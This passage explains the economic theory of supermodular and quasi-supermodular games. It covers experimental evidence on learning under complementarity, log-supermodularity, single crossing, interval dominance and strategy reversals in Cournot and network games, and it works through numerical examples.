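Chen and Gazzale found that a model of noisy best responses to past prices predicted player 2's choices better than a matching model. Once they accounted for how much matching cost player 2, the treatments had no further significant effect on matching. These results are evidence against the possibility that the higher penalties led people to match prices without any role for complementarity.

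In theory, prices in this game converge even without supermodularity, for every β ≥ 0, if players continuously adjust towards their best responses. The students at β = 0 did much worse than that model predicts. Chen and Gazzale fitted a learning model to the data and simulated 500 rounds. With α = 20, 52% of player 1's prices ended near equilibrium at β = 0, compared with 66% to 71% in the other three treatments. For player 2, the share was 57% at β = 0 and 83% to 93% in the others. Chen and Gazzale caution that these results come from a single game. Because that game has only one equilibrium, the experiment also does not test what people do when the bounds are wide.

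### Later evidence

Complementarity can also keep people away from equilibrium. In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) had fixed pairs repeatedly play a game with choices from 0 to 28 and a single equilibrium at 14. They matched the complements and substitutes versions on equilibrium, payoffs from cooperating and steepness of best responses, and found that pairs cooperated significantly more under complements.

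In the versions where higher choices help the other player, full cooperation means choosing about 25.5. The best response to that is 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes, so under complements even a selfish partner follows a cooperative move part of the way. Repeated deletion of strictly dominated choices leaves only 14, and under complements any choice above about 18 is strictly dominated in a single round. Players who keep choosing 25.5 are therefore not adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. In a fixed pair, a player may give up payoff now to influence the partner later, which the learning theorem does not cover.

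Complementarity can also slow adjustment. Potters and Suetens report an experiment by Fehr and Tyran in which prices adjusted more slowly to an economic shock under complements than under substitutes. People who expect others to adjust slowly have a reason to adjust slowly themselves. Bulutay, Cornand and Zylbersztejn (2022), in *Learning to deal with repeated shocks under strategic complementarity*, point out that repeating an identical shock gives players a chance to learn adaptively.

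Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see choices but not payoffs. Vives and Vravosinos describe Amiti and colleagues' study of Belgian manufacturing, which found strong complementarities in pricing among large firms and none among small ones.

*An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) tests whether observed choices could be pure equilibria of a game with monotone best responses, without assuming a formula for payoffs or a rule for choosing among equilibria. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Good conditions encourage entry and a rival's entry discourages it. If both enter under poor conditions, each would have entered whatever the other did, and would still do so under better conditions. So if the mix of firms is the same across markets, the share of markets with two entrants should not fall as conditions improve.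 If it falls by more than chance can explain, the data are inconsistent with the model.

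## Can best responses rise when increasing differences fail?

Best responses can rise even when increasing differences fail, because they depend only on which payoff is larger and not on how much larger it is. Suppose a player and its rival each choose a low or a high strategy, and the player receives:

| Player's strategy | Rival plays low | Rival plays high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 1 |
| High | 8 | 3 |
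| Gain from moving up | 4 | 2 |
| High payoff divided by low payoff | 2 | 3 |

The gain from moving up drops from 4 to 2 when the rival moves up, so increasing differences fail. But moving up doubles the player's payoff against a low rival and triples it against a high one. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences. In base-2 logarithms, the gain from moving up is 1 against a low rival and about 1.58 against a high one, so the log payoffs have increasing differences. The best responses do not change.

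A positive function f is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular, which means that f(a)f(b) ≤ f(a ∨ b)f(a ∧ b) for all a and b. In the table, this inequality is 8 × 1 ≤ 3 × 4. With such a payoff, fees and proportional taxes can affect best responses differently. A fee of 3 on the high strategy changes the gains to 1 and −1, so the best response falls. A tax of 60 per cent on the high strategy's payoff leaves 3.2 against a low rival and 1.2 against a high one, so the best response rises. No proportional tax on the high strategy can make the best response fall, because the high strategy remains worthwhile at tax rates up to one half against a low rival and up to two thirds against a high one.

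Milgrom and Roberts point out that their results on supermodular games use only comparisons between payoffs at pure profiles. The results therefore apply to any game that becomes supermodular when we rescale the players' payoffs. For example, Reinganum's 1981 model of firms racing to patent an innovation is supermodular in log payoffs but not in the original ones. Rescaling can change the mixed equilibria, because a player who faces randomising opponents compares average payoffs, which depend on the sizes of the payoffs and not just their order. But it does not change which strategies strictly dominate which, so the extreme equilibria of the rescaled game also bound the mixed and correlated equilibria of the original one.

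Rescaling payoffs doesn't change best responses, so it cannot make them rise in a game where they fall, such as the Cournot game. That requires a change of strategy coordinates.

### Price competition with logit demand

Logarithms bring many models of price competition into the theory. Suppose a shop pays c for each unit and sells D units at price p. Its profit is (p − c)D, so

log profit = log(p − c) + log D.

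The rival's price r affects only log D, so log profit has increasing differences exactly when log D does. We can express this as a condition on the shop's elasticity of demand, ε = −p ∂log D/∂p, which is roughly the percentage of its sales that it loses by raising its price one per cent. Differentiating with respect to r gives

∂ε/∂r = −p ∂²log D/∂p∂r.

The game in log profits is supermodular when no shop's price elasticity of demand rises with a rival's price, meaning that customers don't become more sensitive to a shop's price when its rivals charge more.

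Logit demand has this property. Each customer buys one unit from one of several shops, and shop i's share of the customers is

sᵢ = kᵢ exp(−λpᵢ) / Σⱼ kⱼ exp(−λpⱼ),

where kᵢ is the shop's appeal and λ is the customers' sensitivity to price. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives ∂log s₁/∂p₁ = −λ(1 − s₁). Since s₁ rises with p₂ at the rate λs₁s₂, the mixed derivative of log s₁ is λ²s₁s₂, which is always positive.

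Profit itself can fail the test. Suppose two equally appealing shops have no costs and share 1,000 customers, with λ = 1. Shop 1's profits at two high prices are:

| Shop 1's price | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 190 | 477 |
| 5 | 90 | 237 |

If shop 1 raises its price from 4 to 5, it loses about 100 in profit when the rival charges 1 and 240 when the rival charges 2, so increasing differences fail for profit. But it keeps 47% of its profit when the rival charges 1 and 50% when the rival charges 2, so the price rise lowers log profit by less when the rival charges more, as increasing differences require. Shop 1's best price rises from about 1.57 to 2 when the rival raises its price from 1 to 2.

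Milgrom and Roberts show that the elasticity condition holds for several standard forms of demand, including linear, logit and constant-elasticity demand. Of the commonly studied forms, only linear demand has increasing differences without the logarithm.

Their test for a unique equilibrium, which adds a payoff's own second derivative to its mixed derivatives, also works on log profit. With logit demand, the shares contribute −λ²s₁(1 − s₁) to the own second derivative and +λ²s₁(1 − s₁) to the sum of the mixed derivatives. These terms cancel because raising all prices by the same amount leaves every share unchanged. Only −1/(p₁ − c)² remains, which is always negative, so there is one pure equilibrium. Taking logs does not change which prices are strictly dominated, so the original game has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. A rise in one shop's unit cost raises every shop's price.

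### Conditions on the direction of a gain

This method requires finding a rescaling that works. Milgrom and Shannon avoided the search by using two conditions that depend only on which of two payoffs is larger.

A payoff f has the single-crossing property if, whenever x is higher than x′ and y is higher than y′,

f(x, y′) ≥ f(x′, y′) implies f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y),

and the same implication holds with > in place of both ≥ signs. If moving up pays against the lower profile, it still pays against the higher one. The gain may shrink, as it does from 4 to 2 in the table, but a positive gain may not become zero or negative.

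Quasi-supermodularity applies the same idea to the components of a player's own strategy. It requires that, for all a and b,

f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b) implies f(a ∨ b) ≥ f(b),

again also with > in place of both ≥ signs.

In Yildiz's statement of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, a player's best responses rise in the strong set order with both the others' strategies and the feasible set if and only if the payoff has these two properties. The proof that they are sufficient follows the proof of Topkis's monotonicity theorem, but uses implications instead of inequalities between gains. Let x′ be a best response to y′ and x a best response to y.

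1. Since x′ is a best response, f(x′, y′) ≥ f(x ∧ x′, y′).
2. By quasi-supermodularity, f(x ∨ x′, y′) ≥ f(x, y′).
3. By single crossing, f(x ∨ x′, y) ≥ f(x, y), so x ∨ x′ is a best response to y.

If x ∧ x′ were not a best response to y′, the first inequality would be strict, and so would the other two. Then x ∨ x′ would do better than x against y, which is impossible.

To prove that the conditions are necessary, we restrict the player's options. If single crossing fails for x and x′, a player with only those two strategies has best responses that do not rise. If quasi-supermodularity fails for a and b, the best choices do not rise when the feasible set changes from {a ∧ b, a} to {b, a ∨ b}, which is higher in the strong set order.

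In a quasi-supermodular game, these two conditions replace supermodularity and increasing differences. Each player still has a largest and a smallest best response, and both rise with the others' strategies, so Tarski's theorem gives a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. The argument for deleting dominated strategies also carries over. Suppose h is a player's largest best response to the highest profile b of the others, and z is a strategy not at or below h. If z did at least as well as z ∧ h against some profile, single crossing would imply the same against b. Quasi-supermodularity would then make z ∨ h at least as good as h against b, so z ∨ h would be a best response to b higher than h, which is impossible. So z ∧ h strictly dominates z. In finite games, the largest and smallest pure equilibria therefore bound the strategies played in mixed and correlated equilibria, as they do in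 supermodular games.

### How weak supermodularity is as an assumption about preferences

When only the ranking of options matters, supermodularity often doesn't restrict that ranking. Chambers and Echenique (2006) proved in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* that if higher options in a finite lattice are always strictly better, the payoffs can be rescaled to be supermodular without changing their order.

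Rescaling the payoffs shows why. We can number the payoff levels from the bottom and replace the payoff at level n with 2ⁿ. If neither a nor b is higher than the other, their join is strictly better than both, so it is at least one level above the better of the two. Its new payoff is at least twice the larger of their new payoffs, and so at least their sum.

Suppose someone values tea at 10, coffee at 10, both at 11 and neither at 0. The second drink adds only 1, so tea and coffee are close substitutes. Rescaling these payoffs to 2, 2, 4 and 1 preserves their ranking and makes them supermodular, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2.

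Chambers and Echenique conclude that data on what consumers buy cannot refute supermodularity. If any utility function explains the purchases, a supermodular one does too. Such data can refute the combination of supermodularity and concavity, because together they imply that a richer consumer does not buy less of any good. *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* extends the result about strictly increasing rankings to a much stronger form of supermodularity.

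The result is less useful in games, because a player whose payoff always rises with its own strategy chooses the highest one. When payoffs rise and then fall, rescaling may not produce increasing differences. Chambers and Echenique reproduce an example from Milgrom and Shannon, which we can read as a player with four strategies facing a rival with two.

| Rival's strategy | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Strategy 4 |
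|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Single crossing holds, and the best responses rise from strategies 2 and 3 to strategy 3 alone. Suppose an increasing function F rescaled the payoffs so that they had increasing differences. Comparing strategies 1 and 2 would give F(4) − F(3) ≥ F(2) − F(1), and comparing strategies 3 and 4 would give F(5) − F(3) ≤ F(2) − F(1). Together these imply F(5) ≤ F(4), which contradicts F being increasing. So some quasi-supermodular games cannot be made supermodular by rescaling payoffs.

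### Why sums cause trouble

Adding payoff functions preserves increasing differences but may not preserve single crossing. Suppose that with probability one half, a player's low strategy yields 4 against a low rival and 1 against a high one, while the high strategy yields 8 and 3. Otherwise, moving up lowers the player's payoff by 3 whatever the rival does. Single crossing holds in both cases, because moving up always helps in the first and always hurts in the second. On average, moving up raises the payoff by 0.5 against a low rival and lowers it by 0.5 against a high one, so the best response falls when the rival moves up.

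*Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) rules this out with a condition on ratios. When moving up brings a loss in one case and a gain in the other, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not rise as the rival moves up. Here it rises from 3/4 to 3/2. If the weight on the case with the gain, relative to the weight on the other case, is between 3/4 and 3/2, the weighted sum is positive when the rival plays low and negative when the rival plays high.

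The problem arises whenever players maximise an average payoff, for example because they do not know each other's costs. It also arises when we add a tax or a subsidy to a payoff.

### When a player can choose from a whole range

Single crossing is necessary only if best responses must rise for every feasible set, including one with only two distant strategies. Many players can choose anything in a range. For them, *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) develops a weaker condition. It requires the single-crossing implication for x and a lower strategy x′ only if, against y′, x is at least as good as every strategy between them.

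For example, suppose a mine earns 3 in its first year, loses 4 in its second and earns 5 in its third. The owner decides how many years to run it, and values money received a year later at a fraction β of money received now. The parameter is β, the owner's patience, but it could equally be another player's strategy.

| Years of operation | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
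| 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3.45 |

When the owner becomes more patient, the best time to run the mine rises from one year to three. Single crossing fails, because an owner choosing only between zero and two years would run the mine if impatient and leave it closed if patient. Interval dominance does not involve this comparison, because one year is better than two. Quah and Strulovici proved that greater patience never shortens the optimal running time, whatever the pattern of gains and losses.

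Their proof uses a derivative test. Interval dominance holds if there is a positive function α(x) that never falls as x rises, such that the marginal payoff at x against the higher profile is at least α(x) times the marginal payoff at x against the lower one. The test applies because greater patience multiplies the value of a payment by a larger factor the later the payment arrives.

The condition also covers single-peaked payoffs whose peak moves up. In another of their examples, a firm chooses its capacity before it knows demand. Suppose it sells at a fixed price of 10 and pays 2 for each unit of capacity. In a quiet year it can sell 4 units, which cost 1 each to make, and in a boom it can sell 6, which cost 6 each. The best capacity rises from 4 to 6. But if the firm could choose only 1 or 12, a capacity of 1 would earn 7 in a quiet year and 2 in a boom, while a capacity of 12 would earn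 12 and 0, so its best choice would fall from 12 to 1.

If strategies are single numbers from a range and best responses exist, interval dominance makes best responses rise in the strong set order, so the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. The deletion step also works. Let h be the largest best response to the highest profile b, and let z be a higher strategy. If some strategy above h were a best choice among those from h to z against a lower profile, interval dominance would make it at least as good as h against b. This would contradict h being the largest best response to b. So h is strictly better than z against every profile, and z can be deleted.

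When strategies have several components, interval dominance alone implies only that a unique best response cannot move to a lower strategy, so some components may still fall while others rise. To rule this out, Quah and Strulovici (2007) used a version of quasi-supermodularity weakened in the same way in *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order*. The feasible set must then be a sublattice with no gaps between its elements.

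### When only two situations matter

Amir and Rietzke's theorem about a function "in between" two payoffs also has a version that depends only on whether a move raises the payoff, not by how much. The in-between function must be quasi-supermodular. If a move to a higher strategy raises the payoff in the lower situation, it must also raise the in-between function, and if it raises the in-between function, it must also raise the payoff in the higher situation.

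This explains a detail of the example of the shop with one van, which chooses between home delivery and a market stall. Suppose doing both costs the shop an extra 1.2.

| Shop's choice | Rival's price t = 0 | Rival's price t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery only | 0 | 2 |
| Stall only | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | −0.2 | 2.3 |

At t = 0 the payoff is not quasi-supermodular, because adding the stall raises the payoff without delivery but not with it. At t = 1 the payoff is quasi-supermodular, because adding either activity always raises it. The payoff at t = 1 can therefore serve as the in-between function, and the best choice rises from the stall alone to both activities. At an extra cost of 1.5, above which the shop gives up the stall, adding the stall to delivery no longer raises the payoff at t = 1, so that payoff is no longer quasi-supermodular.

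Amir and Rietzke also found the exact condition for comparing two payoffs g and h over all feasible sets. Whenever a is at least as good as a ∧ b under g, a ∨ b must be at least as good as b under h. The same must hold with "strictly better" in place of "at least as good". Neither payoff has to be quasi-supermodular.

So if the rival has only two strategies, it is enough for the shop's payoff to be quasi-supermodular against one of them. If every player's best response is unique and rises with the other players' strategies, Tarski's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. Ties can cause difficulty, because a payoff that is not quasi-supermodular may have two best responses and no largest one.

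The theorem can also compare two decision-makers. Amir and Rietzke consider a monopolist selling several products and a planner who maximises total surplus. Suppose extra output of any product reduces, on balance, what the monopolist earns on the units it already sells. Then any increase in output that raises profit also raises surplus. If surplus is supermodular in the outputs, the monopolist's optimal outputs lie below the planner's, even if profit is not supermodular.

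### Weaker orders and strategy sets that are not lattices

If a shop's best prices change from 3, 4 and 5 to 3 and 5, the new set is at least as high as the old one in the weak set order, but not in the strong set order. Set B is at least as high as set A in the weak set order if every element of A has an element of B at or above it, and every element of B has an element of A at or below it. According to *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), the strong set order is common because it yields clean necessity results, not because its extra strength has a natural meaning.

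When strategies are single numbers, best responses that rise in the weak set order ensure a largest and a smallest equilibrium, provided that each set of best responses has a largest and a smallest element. When strategies have several components, the best-response sets may lack these elements, so the existence of an equilibrium requires a further condition. The March 2026 version of *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives one that does not require strategy sets to be lattices.

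In a "pseudo lattice", two strategies may have several minimal upper bounds and several maximal lower bounds. Suppose a supplier sells two kinds of equipment only in the bundles (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are upper bounds of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no bundle below either of them is, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no join. The bundles still form a pseudo lattice, as does every finite partially ordered set with a largest and a smallest element. The theory doesn't cover the shopkeeper with one hour to divide between the till and the shelves, because no choice is the largest.

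A payoff is pseudo quasi-supermodular if the quasi-supermodular implications hold for every such upper and lower bound. Che and colleagues prove that the game has a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium if payoffs also satisfy single crossing and an upper semi-continuity condition in each player's own strategy. A parameter that strengthens every player's incentive to move up raises the set of equilibria in the weak set order. *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities* (Yu, 2024) instead weakens the conditions on payoffs, and proves that pure equilibria exist in a strictly wider class than quasi-supermodular games.

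Che and colleagues also split each condition into two halves, which lets them analyze price wars between shops selling identical goods. Suppose that in the earlier price war, where customers buy 12 − p units at the lower price p, each unit costs a shop 2 and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6. If the rival charges 1, every price from 2 to 6 earns zero profit, and all are best responses. If the rival charges 5, the only best response is 4. The largest best response falls from 6 to 4, but the smallest rises from 2 to 4.

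The implication with strict inequalities still holds, and it is enough to ensure that a smallest equilibrium exists and rises with costs. In this example, there are two equilibria: both shops charge 2, or both charge 3. If the unit cost rises to 3, both shops charge 3 in the smaller equilibrium and 4 in the larger.

Mixed strategies are the main case in which the strategy set is not a lattice. Suppose the shop with one van randomises. One lottery gives both activities or neither with equal probability, and another gives delivery alone or the stall alone with equal probability. One lottery counts as higher than another if every increasing function has at least as high an average under it. The lower bounds of these two lotteries include an equal chance of neither activity and delivery alone, and an equal chance of neither activity and the stall alone. Neither bound is higher than the other,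 and no lower bound is higher than both, so the two lotteries have no greatest lower bound.

Che and colleagues return here to the inequalities between gains because expected payoffs are sums. They prove that the set of all equilibria, including mixed ones, has a largest and a smallest element, both pure. Milgrom and Roberts had proved this for supermodular games with payoffs continuous in the other players' strategies, but Che and colleagues do not need continuity.

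Che and colleagues then apply the method to perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in games where players must give every strategy a small positive probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. In the network that benefits two people only if both join, the equilibrium in which both stay out is not perfect, because joining is better if there is any chance that the other person joins. They prove that their games have a perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, and that the set of perfect equilibria rises in the weak set order when a parameter strengthens the incentives to move up. They do not determine when there is a single largest or smallest perfect equilibrium, since different sequences of small probabilities may have limits that cannot be ranked.

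## When does relabelling or reversing strategies help?

Renaming and reordering strategies can sometimes make a falling best response rise, but rescaling payoffs cannot. A relabelling gives each of a player's strategies a new, distinct name without changing the payoffs. For example, if we describe shop 2 by its discount d₂ = 6 − p₂ instead of its price p₂, a discount of 2 gives both shops the same payoffs as a price of 4 did.

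Relabelling leaves the payoffs of every strategy profile unchanged, so a best response remains the same act. If charging 4 was best before, it is still best when we call it a discount of 2. Neary (2026) points out in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that relabelling neither creates nor destroys equilibria and only renames them. This holds for pure, mixed and correlated equilibria, and strict dominance is preserved too. But relabelling can change which of two strategies counts as higher, and therefore whether best responses rise.

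### Relabelling a game and changing it

A player's new label may depend only on that player's own strategy. This rules out a switch that looks like a relabelling, from setting prices to setting quantities. In the two-shop market, shop 1 sells q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ and shop 2 sells q₂ = 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. Solving these equations for the prices gives

p₁ = 12 − (2q₁ + q₂)/3 and p₂ = 12 − (2q₂ + q₁)/3.

Every pair of prices corresponds to one pair of quantities. But shop 1's price depends on both quantities, so relabelling shop 1's prices cannot turn them into its quantities.

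Whether shops set prices or quantities matters when one shop considers a change by itself. A shop that raises its price expects the rival's sales to rise if the rival's price is fixed, whereas a shop that cuts its sales expects the rival's price to rise if the rival's sales are fixed. In the equilibrium in prices, both shops charge 4, sell 8 and earn 32. If shop 2 had committed to selling 8 instead of charging 4, shop 1 could earn 32.67 by selling 7 units at 4.67 each, so the same prices and sales are not an equilibrium when shops set quantities.

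| What the shops choose | Shop 1's best response | Shop 2's best response | Equilibrium prices | Equilibrium profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose prices | p₁ = 3 + p₂/4 | p₂ = 3 + p₁/4 | 4 and 4 | 32 and 32 |
| Both choose quantities | q₁ = 9 − q₂/4 | q₂ = 9 − q₁/4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 34.56 and 34.56 |
| Shop 1 a quantity, shop 2 a price | q₁ = 6 + p₂/2 | p₂ = 6 − q₁/6 | 4.15 and 4.62 | 34.51 and 31.95 |

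All three rows have the same customers and costs but different equilibria, so they are different games. In the last one, shop 1's best response rises with shop 2's strategy, but shop 2's best response falls as shop 1's strategy rises.

### The sign rule

Suppose each player's strategy is a number. We rename player 1's strategy x₁ as y₁ = g₁(x₁) and player 2's strategy x₂ as y₂ = g₂(x₂), where each function is smooth and has a slope that is either always positive or always negative. Let f be a player's payoff in the old coordinates and F the same payoff in the new ones. A small rise in y₁ changes x₁ by 1/g₁′(x₁) times as much, so

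∂F/∂y₁ = (∂f/∂x₁) / g₁′(x₁).

Now we differentiate with respect to y₂. The slope g₁′(x₁) does not depend on what player 2 does, so it behaves like a constant, and

∂²F/∂y₁∂y₂ = (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂) / (g₁′(x₁) g₂′(x₂)).

Relabelling divides the mixed derivative by the product of the two functions' slopes. This product is positive if both functions are increasing or both are decreasing, in which case the derivative keeps its sign. The sign changes only if exactly one player's order is reversed.

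So no increasing relabelling, however curved, turns substitutes into complements. In the Cournot game with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, for example, the mixed derivative of each firm's profit is −1 in quantities. Since log q has slope 1/q, it is −q₁q₂ in log quantities, which is still negative wherever both firms produce. A continuous one-to-one function on an interval must be either increasing or decreasing, so the only other options are reversals and discontinuous relabellings that scramble the order of the strategies.

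The rule also holds for discrete strategies. Increasing differences means that a player gains at least as much from moving up when the other player's strategy is high as when it is low. Reversing the other player's order swaps these two gains, and reversing the player's own order turns each gain into a loss of the same size. Either change alone reverses the inequality, and both together restore it. For games in which each player has two actions, Neary writes this as a factor of −1 for each of the two players whose actions we swap.

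Increasing relabellings do have a use. They can change a payoff's own second derivative, and the test for a unique equilibrium adds this to the mixed derivatives. Milgrom and Roberts therefore measure prices in logarithms when demand has constant elasticity. Suppose two shops each pay 1 per unit and may charge up to 10, and buyers spend a fixed total, of which shop 1 receives the share p₂/(p₁ + p₂). Apart from a constant, shop 1's log profit is

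log(p₁ − 1) − log p₁ + log p₂ − log(p₁ + p₂).

With ordinary prices, the test fails because its sum is about +0.003 when both shops charge 10. With log prices, the sum is −p₁/(p₁ − 1)², which is negative everywhere, so there is only one equilibrium. Both shops charge 3 in that equilibrium, whichever coordinates we use.

### Two quantity-setters

In the Cournot game without costs, each producer's best response to the other's output q is 6 − q/2, which falls as q rises. Describing producer 2 by the output it holds back reverses the order of its strategies. By the sign rule, this changes both mixed derivatives from −1 to +1, so both best responses rise.

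The highest profile in this order has producer 1 selling 12 and producer 2 selling nothing. If both producers repeatedly choose their best responses from there, their outputs are

(12, 0), (6, 0), (6, 3), (4.5, 3), (4.5, 3.75), and so on towards (4, 4).

Producer 1's output never rises and producer 2's never falls, so the profile moves steadily down in the new order. Starting from the lowest profile, (0, 12), the same steps with the producers swapped lead up to (4, 4). The largest and smallest equilibria therefore coincide, and an output of 4 is the only one that survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Without the reversal, the natural starting point is 12 for both producers. Their outputs then go to 0, 6, 3, 4.5 and so on, approaching 4 but alternating between values below and above it.

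Neary suspects that results about learning under complements have counterparts for substitutes. These counterparts follow directly for games that a reversal makes supermodular. Under the original results, each player's play eventually lies between a lower and an upper limit. Reversing a player's order swaps the lower and upper limits but leaves the strategies between them the same.

The method covers most Cournot duopolies. Let P(Q) be the price at total output Q. Producer 1's revenue is q₁P(Q), and its mixed derivative is P′(Q) + q₁P″(Q). Milgrom and Roberts credit Vives with the result that the reversal works whenever extra output by one producer lowers the other's marginal revenue, meaning that this expression is never positive. Each producer's cost can be any continuous function of its own output, because it doesn't affect the mixed derivative. Vives and Vravosinos state the result for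 strategies with several components. Each player's payoff must be supermodular in its own strategy, and every component of one player's strategy must be a substitute for every component of the other's. Reversing all of a player's components together keeps the payoff supermodular in that player's strategy, because it only swaps joins and meets in the inequality.

The new order also determines which changes in conditions we can make predictions about. Suppose producer 1 must pay 3 per unit. Its incentive to produce falls and producer 2's incentives do not change directly, so the equilibrium must fall in the new order, with producer 1 producing less and producer 2 producing more. Output does change this way, from (4, 4) to (2, 5). But if both producers must pay 3 per unit, both want to produce less, which is a move down for producer 1 and a move up for producer 2. The theorem then doesn't apply,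 although both outputs fall from 4 to 3.

### The best equilibrium for one player and the worst for the other

Suppose each producer also pays a fixed cost of 10 if it sells anything. Against a rival selling 6, its best positive output is 3, which earns only 9 before the fixed cost, so it does better to stay out. There are now three equilibria.

| Outputs | Producer 1's profit | Producer 2's profit |
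|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 26 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 26 |

No two of these equilibria can be compared in the original order. After the reversal, (6, 0) is the largest, (4, 4) is in the middle and (0, 6) is the smallest, and the two producers have opposite preferences over the three. Milgrom and Roberts prove that when some players' payoffs rise with the others' strategies and the remaining players' payoffs fall, the largest equilibrium is always the best for the first group and the worst for the second. Here, producer 1 gains when producer 2 holds back more, and producer 2 loses when producer 1 sells more. In the business partnership, each player gains from the other's effort, so they agree about which equilibrium is best.

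Milgrom and Roberts also apply the reversal to an oil-drilling game that simplifies a model by Hendricks and Kovenock. Two firms own tracts of land with the same unknown value v. Each can pay c to drill now, or wait. If only one drills now, the other learns v and drills later only if that is worthwhile, so it earns δ max(0, v − c), where δ is a discount factor. If neither drills now, the game ends and both get nothing.

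Suppose v is 10 or 0 with equal probability, c is 4 and δ is 0.9. Drilling now is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average, whatever the other firm does. Waiting while the other firm drills is worth 0.9 × ½ × 6 = 2.7, because the firm avoids paying for a dry well.

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 waits | Firm 2 drills |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 2.7 |
| Drills | 1 | 1 |

Firm 1 gains 1 from drilling if firm 2 waits and loses 1.7 if firm 2 drills, so drilling decisions are substitutes. They become complements if we treat drilling as the higher strategy for firm 1 and waiting as the higher strategy for firm 2. In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm drills and the other waits, and each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it waits.

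In the full game, each firm first receives a geological report, and a strategy is a rule specifying which reports lead it to drill at once. For firm 1, one rule is higher than another if it calls for drilling after all the same reports, and possibly more. For firm 2, the order is reversed. For any reports and any oil value v, the firms' decisions interact in firm 1's payoff only through a loss of δ max(0, v − c) when both drill. With firm 2's order reversed, this interaction has increasing differences, which averaging over reports and values preserves. The game therefore has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Firm 1's best equilibrium, which is also firm 2's worst, is the one in which firm 2 drills early most often.

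### Three or more players

With more players, one reversal affects several relationships at once. Suppose strategies are numbers, and draw a link between two players whenever either one's strategy affects the other's incentives. Reversals can make every mixed derivative non-negative exactly when the following conditions hold:

1. Each mixed derivative keeps one sign at all profiles. A reversal changes the sign everywhere, so it cannot repair a derivative that is positive at some profiles and negative at others.
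2. The two players on a link do not disagree about its sign. A reversal by either of them changes the sign for both.
3. The players split into two groups, with complements inside each group and substitutes across the two. One group may be empty.

If these conditions hold, we reverse the strategy order of every player in one group. Links between the groups change sign once, while links inside a group change sign twice or not at all, so they keep their original sign. Conversely, if some set of reversals works, the reversed players and the rest form the two groups.

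The third condition holds exactly when every cycle contains an even number of negative links, where a cycle is a route along links that returns to its starting point without repeating a player. If the players can be split into two groups as the condition requires, the negative links are the ones that cross between groups, and a cycle must cross an even number of times to end where it started. For the converse, we put any player in group A and follow the links outwards, assigning the next player to the same group if the link is positive and to the other group if it is negative. Two routes could assign the same player to different groups only if together they contained an odd number of negative links, and then some cycle would also contain an odd number. This procedure needs only one pass through the network, so we don't have to try every combination of reversals.

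Matching pennies violates the second condition. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If we swap the names of heads and tails for player 1 alone, player 1 wants the labels to differ and player 2 wants them to match, so they still disagree. No reordering of the strategies can make the game supermodular, because every supermodular game has a pure equilibrium and matching pennies has none.

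Some games violate the conditions and still have a pure equilibrium. Suppose buyers always spend 12 in total on the output of two producers. The mixed derivative of each producer's profit is then positive when it sells more than its rival and negative when it sells less. This violates the first two conditions, because each derivative changes sign and the two have opposite signs whenever the outputs differ. But if each unit costs 1 to produce, there is an equilibrium in which each producer sells 3 units.

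### Triangles and rings

Three producers who all sell the same good have three negative links, one between each pair. Reversing the order of producer 3's strategies makes its links with the other two positive, but producers 1 and 2 remain substitutes. Reversing two producers changes the same links as reversing the third, and reversing all three changes none, so no choice of reversals makes every link positive.

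With three producers, a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃ and no costs, the game has an equilibrium in which each producer sells 3. But equilibria no longer bound the outputs that survive repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Any output q between 0 and 6 is the best response to two rivals who each sell 6 − q, so all of these outputs survive, whereas only 4 survived with two producers. If all three start at 0 and repeatedly choose their best responses simultaneously, they alternate between 6 and 0 forever.

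Suppose four producers sit around a lake and each competes only with its two neighbours. Producer 1's price is 12 − q₁ − q₂ − q₄, and the others' prices follow the same pattern. The only cycle has four negative links, so reversing producers 2 and 4 makes all of them positive. From the highest profile in the new order, (12, 0, 12, 0), one round of best responses leads to (6, 0, 6, 0), which is the largest equilibrium. The smallest is (0, 6, 0, 6). Every profile of the form (t, 6 − t, t, 6 − t) between them is also an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, all ranked by t in the new order. Each producer's equilibrium profit is the square of its output. Producers 1 and 3 therefore earn 36 each in the largest equilibrium and nothing in the smallest, while producers 2 and 4 earn nothing in the largest and 36 each in the smallest. With five producers around the lake, the cycle would have an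 odd number of negative links, and no reversal could make them all positive.

When all links are negative, the condition is that the network is bipartite, meaning that its players can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. Networks of buyers and sellers, or of workers and firms, have this structure. Neary proves that when each player has two actions, a network is bipartite if and only if every game of strategic substitutes on it has a pure equilibrium.

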